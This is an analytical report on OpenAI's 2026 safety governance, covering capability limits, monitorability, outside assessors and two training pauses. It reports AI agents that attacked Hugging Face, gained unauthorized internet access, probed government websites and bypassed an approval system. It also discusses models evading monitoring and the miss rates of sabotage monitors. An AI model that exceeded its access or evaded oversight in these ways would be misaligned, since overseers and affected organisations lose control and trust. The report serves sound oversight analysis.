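The utility is still better off than if it had never looked, since most of those flaws were there all along. It can also repair the most dangerous ones first. But attackers can use similar models to search the same software, and they need to find only one flaw. If a system has 100 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, the attack is almost certain to succeed. Repairing 80 of them only lowers the chance to about 64%. Repairing 95 lowers it to about 23%. Partial repair can therefore give much less protection than the number of fixes suggests, though monitoring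 and backup defences would reduce the risk.

A fix can increase the danger for a while. When a maintainer publishes one for a popular open-source program, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A water plant may take weeks to install an update because its engineers first have to make sure it won't stop the pumps. Some old equipment has no manufacturer left to write a fix.

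OpenAI writes that the goal is "not just to find more vulnerabilities, but to fix them faster". It has published the design of what it calls a Defense Factory, in which AI agents find flaws, check that they are real and prepare tested fixes for review. It is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports local governments, public hospitals and utilities. The pilot trains an initial group of defenders to decide which flaws matter most and coordinate repairs.

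These are the right bottlenecks to work on, but credits can't remove all of them. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that infrastructure operators have long lacked budget, staff and time. Free access to a model helps with the budget and may save some time, but a small utility still needs an engineer who can install the fix and reverse it if something breaks.

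OpenAI could make the programme much easier to judge by publishing how many serious flaws the programme's users confirmed, what share they repaired and how long a typical repair took. The total value of the credits spent would measure only how much they used the models.

### Whether resilience shifts the burden

A natural objection is that a developer makes money from a powerful model, while utilities, hospitals and taxpayers have to protect themselves against what people can do with it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its $1 billion for defenders on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, a model that the company said could at times try to evade human monitoring.

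In an interview with Heath, Zaremba said "There is no way to align fire," and said the same of electricity. "We need to be resilient to the outcomes," he added. Heath thinks the word "resilience" implies that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable.

The comparison with fire is weak on responsibility, because nobody designs or sells fire, whereas OpenAI chooses what to train, when to release it and who can use it. Electricity is a better comparison, but it suggests that responsibility lies with the people who build and install the technology. Zaremba's own essay credits insulated wires and circuit breakers with making electricity safer. Those are changes to the technology itself, and manufacturers and electricians had to make them, so households weren't left to protect themselves.

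In fairness to Zaremba, he had just told Heath that people could still lose their jobs even if OpenAI made the safest models in the world. He is right, and alignment at OpenAI can't prevent an attack that uses another company's model either.

In his essay, Zaremba also keeps the safety of AI models among the programme's four funding areas, to "solidify humanity's control of the models we create", and calls for public infrastructure to check that models are safe in use. This is good evidence that resilience hasn't replaced model safety. The evidence is weaker on funding, because he doesn't say how much of the money will go to each area.

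Whether the arrangement is fair depends partly on what would happen if OpenAI delayed a release. Suppose that delaying a dangerous capability by a year would cost OpenAI $200 million, and that releasing it early would force everyone else to spend $1 billion on rushed defences. A company that counted only its own costs would release it early. But if a rival were going to release the same capability a month later, OpenAI's delay would save the public very little. The objection is therefore strongest when OpenAI is clearly ahead, and weakest when several developers have similar capabilities. When they do, the world needs defences that, in SecureBio's words, "don't depend on any single company's safeguards".

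OpenAI pays part of the cost of these defences. The Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in the company, and the company provides the Daybreak credits. Utilities still have to provide staff to make the repairs, and a national detection system would probably need public money. The credits may also bring OpenAI business, because a utility that has built its security work around Daybreak could find it hard to stop using it when the credits run out.

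Better defences could also lead developers to relax their own safeguards. That would be a mistake at present, because faster detection of an outbreak does not prevent the attack, and most of the other defences are at an early stage. Independent evaluators could warn the public if developers did this, but some of them may depend on the Foundation for money. SecureBio, which both tests OpenAI's models and looks for pathogens, addressed this by accepting the grant for detection only. Its two divisions have separate leadership and budgets, and the grant places no limits on what it can publish.

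Those terms are good, but any group that hopes for another grant has some reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation could reduce that pressure by funding evaluators for several years at a time, so that a harsh report on one OpenAI model wouldn't endanger the next year's budget.

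## Cooperation with governments and rival developers

OpenAI can pay for evaluators and cyber credits by itself, but it needs governments and what Altman calls "other AGI efforts" to pass laws or slow rival developers. Between June and November 2026, the company made five main proposals for how they might all work together.

| Date | Proposal | Who would decide | What would trigger action | Who would enforce it |
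|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | A federal framework with a stronger testing centre | Congress, then the centre | A model ranks among the most capable | No penalty named |
| 8 June | An international organization that could slow development | Nobody named | "When needed" | Nobody named |
| 1 July | A US-led forum that sets standards | Governments, technical experts and others | Someone breaks the forum's rules | The forum, apparently by withholding access to AI |
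| 9 September | Mandatory federal rules, with voluntary industry standards in the meantime | Congress, and the laboratories until it acts | A developer can't meet shared safety bars, which nobody has set | The government for the rules, nobody for the standards |
| 30 November | Limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people | "Society" | A model reaches a threshold without adequate safeguards | Nobody named |

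Over these six months OpenAI became more specific about when development should stop and less specific about who would stop it.

### The proposals from June to September

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) starts from three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI wants Congress to build a national framework on them and to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre. In a policy agenda published the same day, OpenAI added that the law should require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, create a system of independent assessors and track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

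This is the most practical of the five proposals, because CAISI already exists and OpenAI has a voluntary testing agreement with it. But the agenda doesn't cover what would happen if a model did badly in testing. Unless the government could block a release, compulsory testing would inform it but leave the decision with the developer.

OpenAI also wants the federal framework, once it is comprehensive, to override state laws on the same risks. One set of rules would be simpler to follow than fifty. The danger is that Congress replaces the state laws with weaker rules, so one way to judge OpenAI's support for a particular bill is to compare that bill with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

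Five days later, Altman and Pachocki wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organization to coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development so that resilience, safety and alignment could keep up. They gave a good reason, that commercial and national competition are hard to escape, but didn't describe how the organization would work. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that the idea is in tension with the first goal in the same plan, an automated AI researcher. The two don't quite contradict each other, since a company can build quickly and still want someone to be able to stop everyone at once, but OpenAI would be speeding up the development that the organization would have to slow.

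In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI had already called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, and admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for the public to set limits on them. The 2026 plan doesn't include one either.

Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a proposed body of government representatives, independent technical experts and others that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules. Altman modelled it on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were still building up their arsenals.

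The IAEA comparison is fair evidence that rivals can cooperate on something dangerous, but it is weaker on verification. IAEA inspectors can count fuel elements, seal containers and install cameras at an enrichment plant, whereas developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into, as SiliconANGLE notes. An inspector could count the chips in such a building or measure its electricity use, but neither figure would show whether the developer had run its safety tests honestly.

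Altman's one apparent penalty, loss of access, could work against a country that depends on American models. It would do little to China or to a laboratory that builds its own models, even though Altman wanted the forum to act as a check "over the labs". Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that week that the G7 governments should accept the industry's help with standards only if the result was enforceable.

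In September, OpenAI asked for binding rules in stronger terms than before. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national requirements that depend on a model's capabilities (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that governments should set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and that safety should come first if developers can't meet those bars without slowing capability growth. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would back state laws and work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support".

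Lehane endorsed four California bills the same day. One would set up a process for approving independent assessors, and another would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. He acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them and had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. Altman promised this kind of open change of position under adaptability. But all four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI could influence only the governor's decision to sign them. An endorsement while legislators were still negotiating would have been harder for OpenAI to make and would have mattered more.

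Altman took the case for shared standards to the UN Security Council later in September, asking countries to adopt them.

### The November proposal to limit superintelligence

In their 30 November statement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. They proposed two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient.

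*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. The proposal is therefore closer to a series of limits than to a single fixed one, and each stage needs a way to measure capability and a condition for moving to the next.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. Jakub Pachocki had made the technical case on 22 November, and *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported it as a call for limits across the industry. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. They then test it on text it has never seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p* over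 all the tokens, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's unpublished code. The last column assumes the usual natural logarithm.

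| Point in OpenAI's progress | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences look tiny for such large changes in ability. Part of Pachocki's point is that developers can use a number that changes slowly and fairly predictably to tell that something new is coming, even when no test exists for it. He wrote that he doesn't know what the next abilities will be.

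Opening the first gate depends on monitorability, meaning whether people can still tell what a model is doing and why. Developers rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models will more often recognise that they are in a test or in training. In his proposed solution, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

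Tying the limit to monitoring makes sense, because a developer that can't see what its model is doing can't trust most of its other safety evidence. But "monitorable" would need to be defined as exactly as the loss. Suppose the standard required a monitor to catch sabotage that testers had planted in a model's work. Even if the monitor caught all 100 of 100 attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A model that attempted sabotage 1,000 times might then get past the monitor about 30 times, and real attempts might be harder to spot than planted ones.

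Constantin notes that OpenAI gives no number for the first limit and names nobody to check compliance or punish a breach. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the two principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems unfair to the idea, since a developer that accepted the principles would have to give the others evidence before going further. But it is accurate about the practical effect so far, because no developer has to do anything differently until someone sets the number.

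### Whether perplexity can compare rival laboratories

Rival laboratories could use perplexity for a shared limit only if the same score meant the same thing at each of them, and at present it doesn't. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, but the first splits it into 125 tokens and the second into 150. Their average losses per token are then 0.80 and 0.67. The second model would seem to have gone past Pachocki's danger window, although it predicts the text no better than the first.

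Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens easily fixes that problem. The choice of text is a harder problem, because each laboratory tests on its own private code, and tidy, repetitive code is easier to predict than messy code. A neutral body could run every model on one secret test, but the laboratories would have to give that body access to their unfinished models and trust it to keep the test from leaking into anyone's training data.

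Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the comparability problem and a more serious one in a reply on 4 December. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results and can make it much more capable without improving its perplexity. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both had a loss near 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan argued that if developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put their effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

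Pachocki left some room for this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's example is still evidence against relying on a single number, and against Pachocki's claim that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. A workable agreement would probably need at least one measure for each stage of training. Even those measures wouldn't provide the comparison with people that OpenAI's first principle requires, because a score for predicting code doesn't show how far a model is ahead of a human scientist or negotiator.

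The exchange is still some of the better evidence that rivals can cooperate. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", in a passage that Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes with thanks for the disclosure. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own curve. Neither company had to publish, and each now has some of the information about the other that a shared limit would require.

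### What OpenAI has done or accepted

OpenAI's actions since April are more modest than its proposals, and most of them are voluntary.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Gives GPT-5.6 first to partners the US government approved | Formally, but under pressure |
| 29 September | Signs the White House accord on AI safety | Yes |
| 16 November | Announces agreements with four outside assessors | Yes |
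| 22 November | Publishes its perplexity scores | Yes |
| By mid-October | Faces questions from the European Commission | No |

OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a group of government-approved partners, SiliconANGLE reported. This is the clearest case since April of OpenAI letting a government influence a release, but the agreement may not have been entirely voluntary. Earlier that month, the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to the two strongest models of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, forcing Anthropic to withdraw them temporarily. This gave OpenAI good reason to agree. The restriction also lasted only 13 days, so it reveals little about whether OpenAI would accept a delay that cost it significant revenue.

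Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the accord on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its four commitments centre on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation.

The original accord had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. These deadlines make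 the accord easier to check than anything in Altman's resilience passage. But the pledges remain voluntary, and a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who never finishes a report, because the accord sets no date for one.

OpenAI has also joined efforts to write common technical standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains its support for Appia, a body that aims to make safety practices work across companies, countries and suppliers.

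OpenAI's cooperation with governments is voluntary except in Europe, where the EU's AI Act is binding law. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Signing the code of practice that accompanies the Act was optional, and OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. If it does, it will be able to demand documents from OpenAI, and how fully the company responds will be better evidence of its support for public oversight than another proposal.

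### The outside assessors

Altman made his most specific promise about outside scrutiny on 12 September, when he said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for their work, including giving developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations.

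| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
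| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), considers the programme's partners credible and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but he thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than independent assessment. His larger criticism is that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

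The assessors' own accounts support his claim. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots".

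OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The first point is only partly right. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara et al., 2026) was published on 21 September, eight weeks before the programme began. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for raising concerns. OpenAI does well on the last, since Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The six-week pilot isn't continuous, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

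Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release, so some of the worst behaviour may occur in models that the public won't read about. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report and can halt a release. That is a real safeguard, but the public must rely on the committee to act.

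The assessors secured the right to describe the limits of their assessments. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. In the first reports, those passages are probably worth reading before the findings. If OpenAI refused little and the refusals didn't affect the conclusions, the gap between Altman's promise and the programme will matter much less.

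### Political spending and advocacy

Policy proposals are only one way OpenAI can influence governments. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), the company states that it has given nothing to candidates, campaigns or super PACs, the American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It has no employee-funded political committee, and it promises to be open about any change. It also writes that AI groups should be honest about whom they represent.

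Brockman and his wife have supported Leading the Future, a super PAC, which complicates OpenAI's position. OpenAI says this support is personal and that it neither directs the group nor sees into its operations. In November 2025, the group announced a campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the state laws OpenAI says it supports.

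Nothing here shows that OpenAI's statement is false. A company can't control what its president does with his own money, and Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI, which overlaps with OpenAI's position. But Brockman, as president, also signed the November statement on limiting superintelligence. A legislator who reads that statement and then sees his money spent against the sponsor of a safety law could reasonably wonder which to believe. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by publicly opposing such a campaign when it targets a law the company endorses.

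The June statement covers donations but gives no figure for lobbying, which OpenAI does in its own name. Its spending on federal lobbying is public because US companies have to disclose it every quarter. Those disclosures name bills and subjects but usually not the position a company took. To check whether OpenAI's private requests are consistent with Lehane's call for mandatory rules, an outsider would need the amendments and letters OpenAI sends to legislators.

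### Incumbents and the cautious laboratory

Critics of safety rules that leading companies help write often argue that the rules protect those companies. A requirement that costs $20 million a year is trivial for OpenAI but would ruin a start-up with a budget of $20 million. Lehane answers that federal requirements should apply only to the few well-funded frontier laboratories and should not become a way to restrict open models. He adds that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules today, so public standards would reduce their power.

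This is a good answer for small firms but a weaker one for a company about to join the frontier, which would face the full requirements just as it became a competitive threat. The November limits would work differently. A cap on capability stops the leader first and lets a rival three months behind catch up, so it is an odd thing for a leader to propose purely out of self-interest. The second principle could restore the leaders' advantage, however, if passing a threshold required safeguards that only the largest companies could build or that only their own methods could satisfy. An outside body should therefore set the safeguard requirements, so that the leaders do not set the conditions of entry for their competitors.

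OpenAI's main argument for shared rules is that without them, a cautious laboratory falls behind its rivals. In the November statement, it cited its own September halt, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wrote the Charter's stop-and-assist clause to relieve this pressure, and the reasoning is sound but limited.

But the same reasoning counts against voluntary standards. If three of four leading laboratories honour a limit, the fourth has more to gain by breaking it, so an agreement without inspections or penalties is weakest when it matters most. National competition adds to the problem. OpenAI acknowledges in the November statement that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, and a government that sees AI that way may not want to enforce a limit on its own companies.

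Competition is also no reason for OpenAI to avoid steps that would put it at little disadvantage. It could state the loss at which it thinks the first limit should be set, and promise to stop there if Anthropic and Google made the same promise.

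## The training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models in 2026 without waiting for Anthropic or Google to promise the same. It did so both times because models it was training or testing had reached outside systems they were not meant to reach. The pauses are the closest test so far of Altman's forecast that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with others to solve serious problems before going further.

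OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, but it had begun in late July, and the main part was already over.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted by | The July attack on Hugging Face, then signs that the Astra model might be critically good at hacking | A research model's unauthorized internet access on 20 September |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, some Astra work, and the largest planned training run | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models |
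| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, and products | Product releases, including GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September |
| Length | Two weeks for the main pause, longer for the largest run and some Astra work | Between 6 and 11 days |
| Condition for restarting | For the largest run, proven safeguards and more evidence of alignment | A confirmed repair and further attacks on its own defences |
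| When OpenAI announced the restart | By 28 August, for the largest run | 23 October, 22 days after the restart |

### From the July incident to the launch of Astra

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The company had missed earlier chances to stop the test. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June staff connected suspicious activity with the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

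After the attack, OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

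In early August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. Roughly, a model at that level can attack well-defended systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI paused all work on it that didn't meet stricter security standards. This part of the slowdown was less voluntary than the rest because OpenAI's own framework required it, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out.

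Monitoring was among the biggest changes. OpenAI's monitors had covered the work it considered riskiest, but they weren't running on the test that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

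An hour is far better than the week that OpenAI took, according to Not For Private Gain, to realise that its models were behind the attack. But the models took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face over a weekend, or about 350 an hour, so a model could still do a lot before anyone stopped it.

OpenAI had restarted its largest training run by 28 August, and it launched Astra on 3 September.

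### The second incident

An unreleased research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted the training run. OpenAI reported the incident on 25 September and said it was pausing again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll, who leads some of OpenAI's preparedness work, as writing that all use of the company's most capable models "remains stopped". The word "remains" suggests that the halt began before the announcement.

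OpenAI set more specific conditions for restarting than it had in August. It wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap in its controls and to test the system further by attacking it. It tightened security, blocked internet access during frontier training, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

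It is hard to know how reassuring those results are, because a search that finds new flaws also suggests there may be more. If the system had ten flaws and the agents had an independent 80% chance of finding each one, they would have only about an 11% chance of finding all ten. Barring internet access is a sensible extra precaution, but the models in July and September weren't supposed to have open access either.

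The tests had one clear public benefit. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and its maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported it. Altman called for this kind of help with open-source security under the resilience principle.

### Whether OpenAI worked with others

Altman's forecast in *Our principles* mentions governments, international agencies and other AGI developers. There is no public evidence that any of them helped decide when OpenAI stopped or restarted training.

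Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI warned US federal agencies about several incidents over the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions while searching government websites. It has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In August, it also planned to have government agencies help test Astra's abilities. This could have given them some influence over the model's safeguards, but no say over the pause. President Trump didn't seem to want a say. In the week of the second pause, he told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

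Rival developers weren't involved either. Jakub Pachocki said in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries", Fortune reported. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

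Outsiders helped with the investigation, but OpenAI alone decided when it had solved the problem well enough to continue. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to reconstruct the attack, the security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings, and METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research assessed how the models had behaved.

It makes sense for a company to be able to pause training on its own, because waiting for a government's permission would let the harm continue. Restarting is less urgent, so OpenAI could have asked an outside body to review the repairs before 1 October, even if that had added a week or two to the pause.

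### Who decided, and what the states require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. When OpenAI announced the first pause, it wrote that "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and did not say who had made the decision.

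OpenAI (2026) said in its July disclosure that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls and that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether the committee had any role in the decisions before the attack.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, by the group's count. Four are especially relevant to a training pause.

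| What OpenAI agreed to | How it applies to a pause |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, directors of the business consider only the mission | Shareholders' losses are not a valid reason to restart |
| The committee oversees safety in both the development and the deployment of models | Its oversight covers training as well as release |
| The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release | Its power to halt a training run is less clear |
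| The business gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | The committee should have help in checking whether a restart is safe |

None of these commitments specifies when OpenAI should pause. The duty to consider only the mission keeps directors from weighing financial interests, but it still leaves some room to consider competition. A director could argue in good faith that falling behind a careless rival would make AGI less likely to benefit humanity, and vote to restart training for that reason. Outsiders would find it hard to tell that argument from a commercial one.

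The uncertainty about training is more serious. The agreements mention halting releases, but both incidents happened inside OpenAI, so blocking a release would have done nothing. The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and that right might well cover training. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained how it interprets the wording. It could settle the question by releasing the relevant clause.

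The committee also needs staff to do the checking. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any dedicated staff, and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise of resources. Paul Christiano's appointment gives the committee an experienced alignment researcher, but he can't replace a team with time to inspect OpenAI's systems.

In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. California can penalize OpenAI for violating it, but Not For Private Gain found that it omits the Preparedness Framework's rule on stopping development at the Critical level and mostly covers models in external use. The rule that slowed Astra therefore seems to be one that OpenAI enforces on itself.

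That rule was also incomplete. OpenAI had planned to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but it was still designing them when it already had a model that might need them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when it announced the first pause. According to Not For Private Gain, it restarted its largest run without having published the new version.

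### Harm that users could not have revealed

The most capable model in the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available by then, but OpenAI was testing it with weaker refusals and without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI could not have learned of the danger from either model by watching customers use ChatGPT.

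Releasing in smaller steps wouldn't have helped. It could even have encouraged false confidence, since a model's good record with customers would have been weak evidence of how it behaved with fewer restrictions in a test.

OpenAI can still proceed in small steps inside the company. In August, it used smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards before starting its largest run. It had also paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks, after the model found ways around the company's approval system. Staff rebuilt the safeguards and turned the incidents into new tests. This is much the same process OpenAI used for GPT-3, with its own employees as the first users.

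But outsiders can't watch those steps. Journalists and independent researchers can often discover a released model's misbehavior themselves, but when a model misbehaves in training, they usually depend on OpenAI, or a victim such as Hugging Face, to notice and report it. The embedded assessors that OpenAI has since invited in are therefore more important to this part of its strategy than careful product launches.

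### How much credit OpenAI deserves

OpenAI has a good case that it acted responsibly. No regulator ordered either pause, and the company reported both publicly. It wrote in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The second pause is particularly encouraging because OpenAI stopped for a much smaller incident. In early July, it had resumed testing three days after its agents crashed a server. In September, it halted work on all its most capable models after one model had limited internet access. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by tbreak, was "very happy to see" the first pause, though he added that the details and follow-through mattered.

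The commercial cost is harder to see. Even with the pause, the gap between GPT-5.6 and Astra was shorter than the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI might have launched Astra even sooner without the pause, but customers would hardly have noticed a delay.

The first repairs didn't prevent a second incident. Kahn's conclusion that they were insufficient is fair, since OpenAI admitted to a gap in its network controls. The September incident may also have been larger than OpenAI reported. Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions about it. Still, the repairs could have helped even though a smaller failure followed them.

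OpenAI's record is weaker on how it decided to restart. In an interview published on 15 September, Altman argued that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Thirteen days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI resumed training three days later. In its September statement, it had promised only to wait until "we are confident" in the additional safeguards, which left the judgement to the company.

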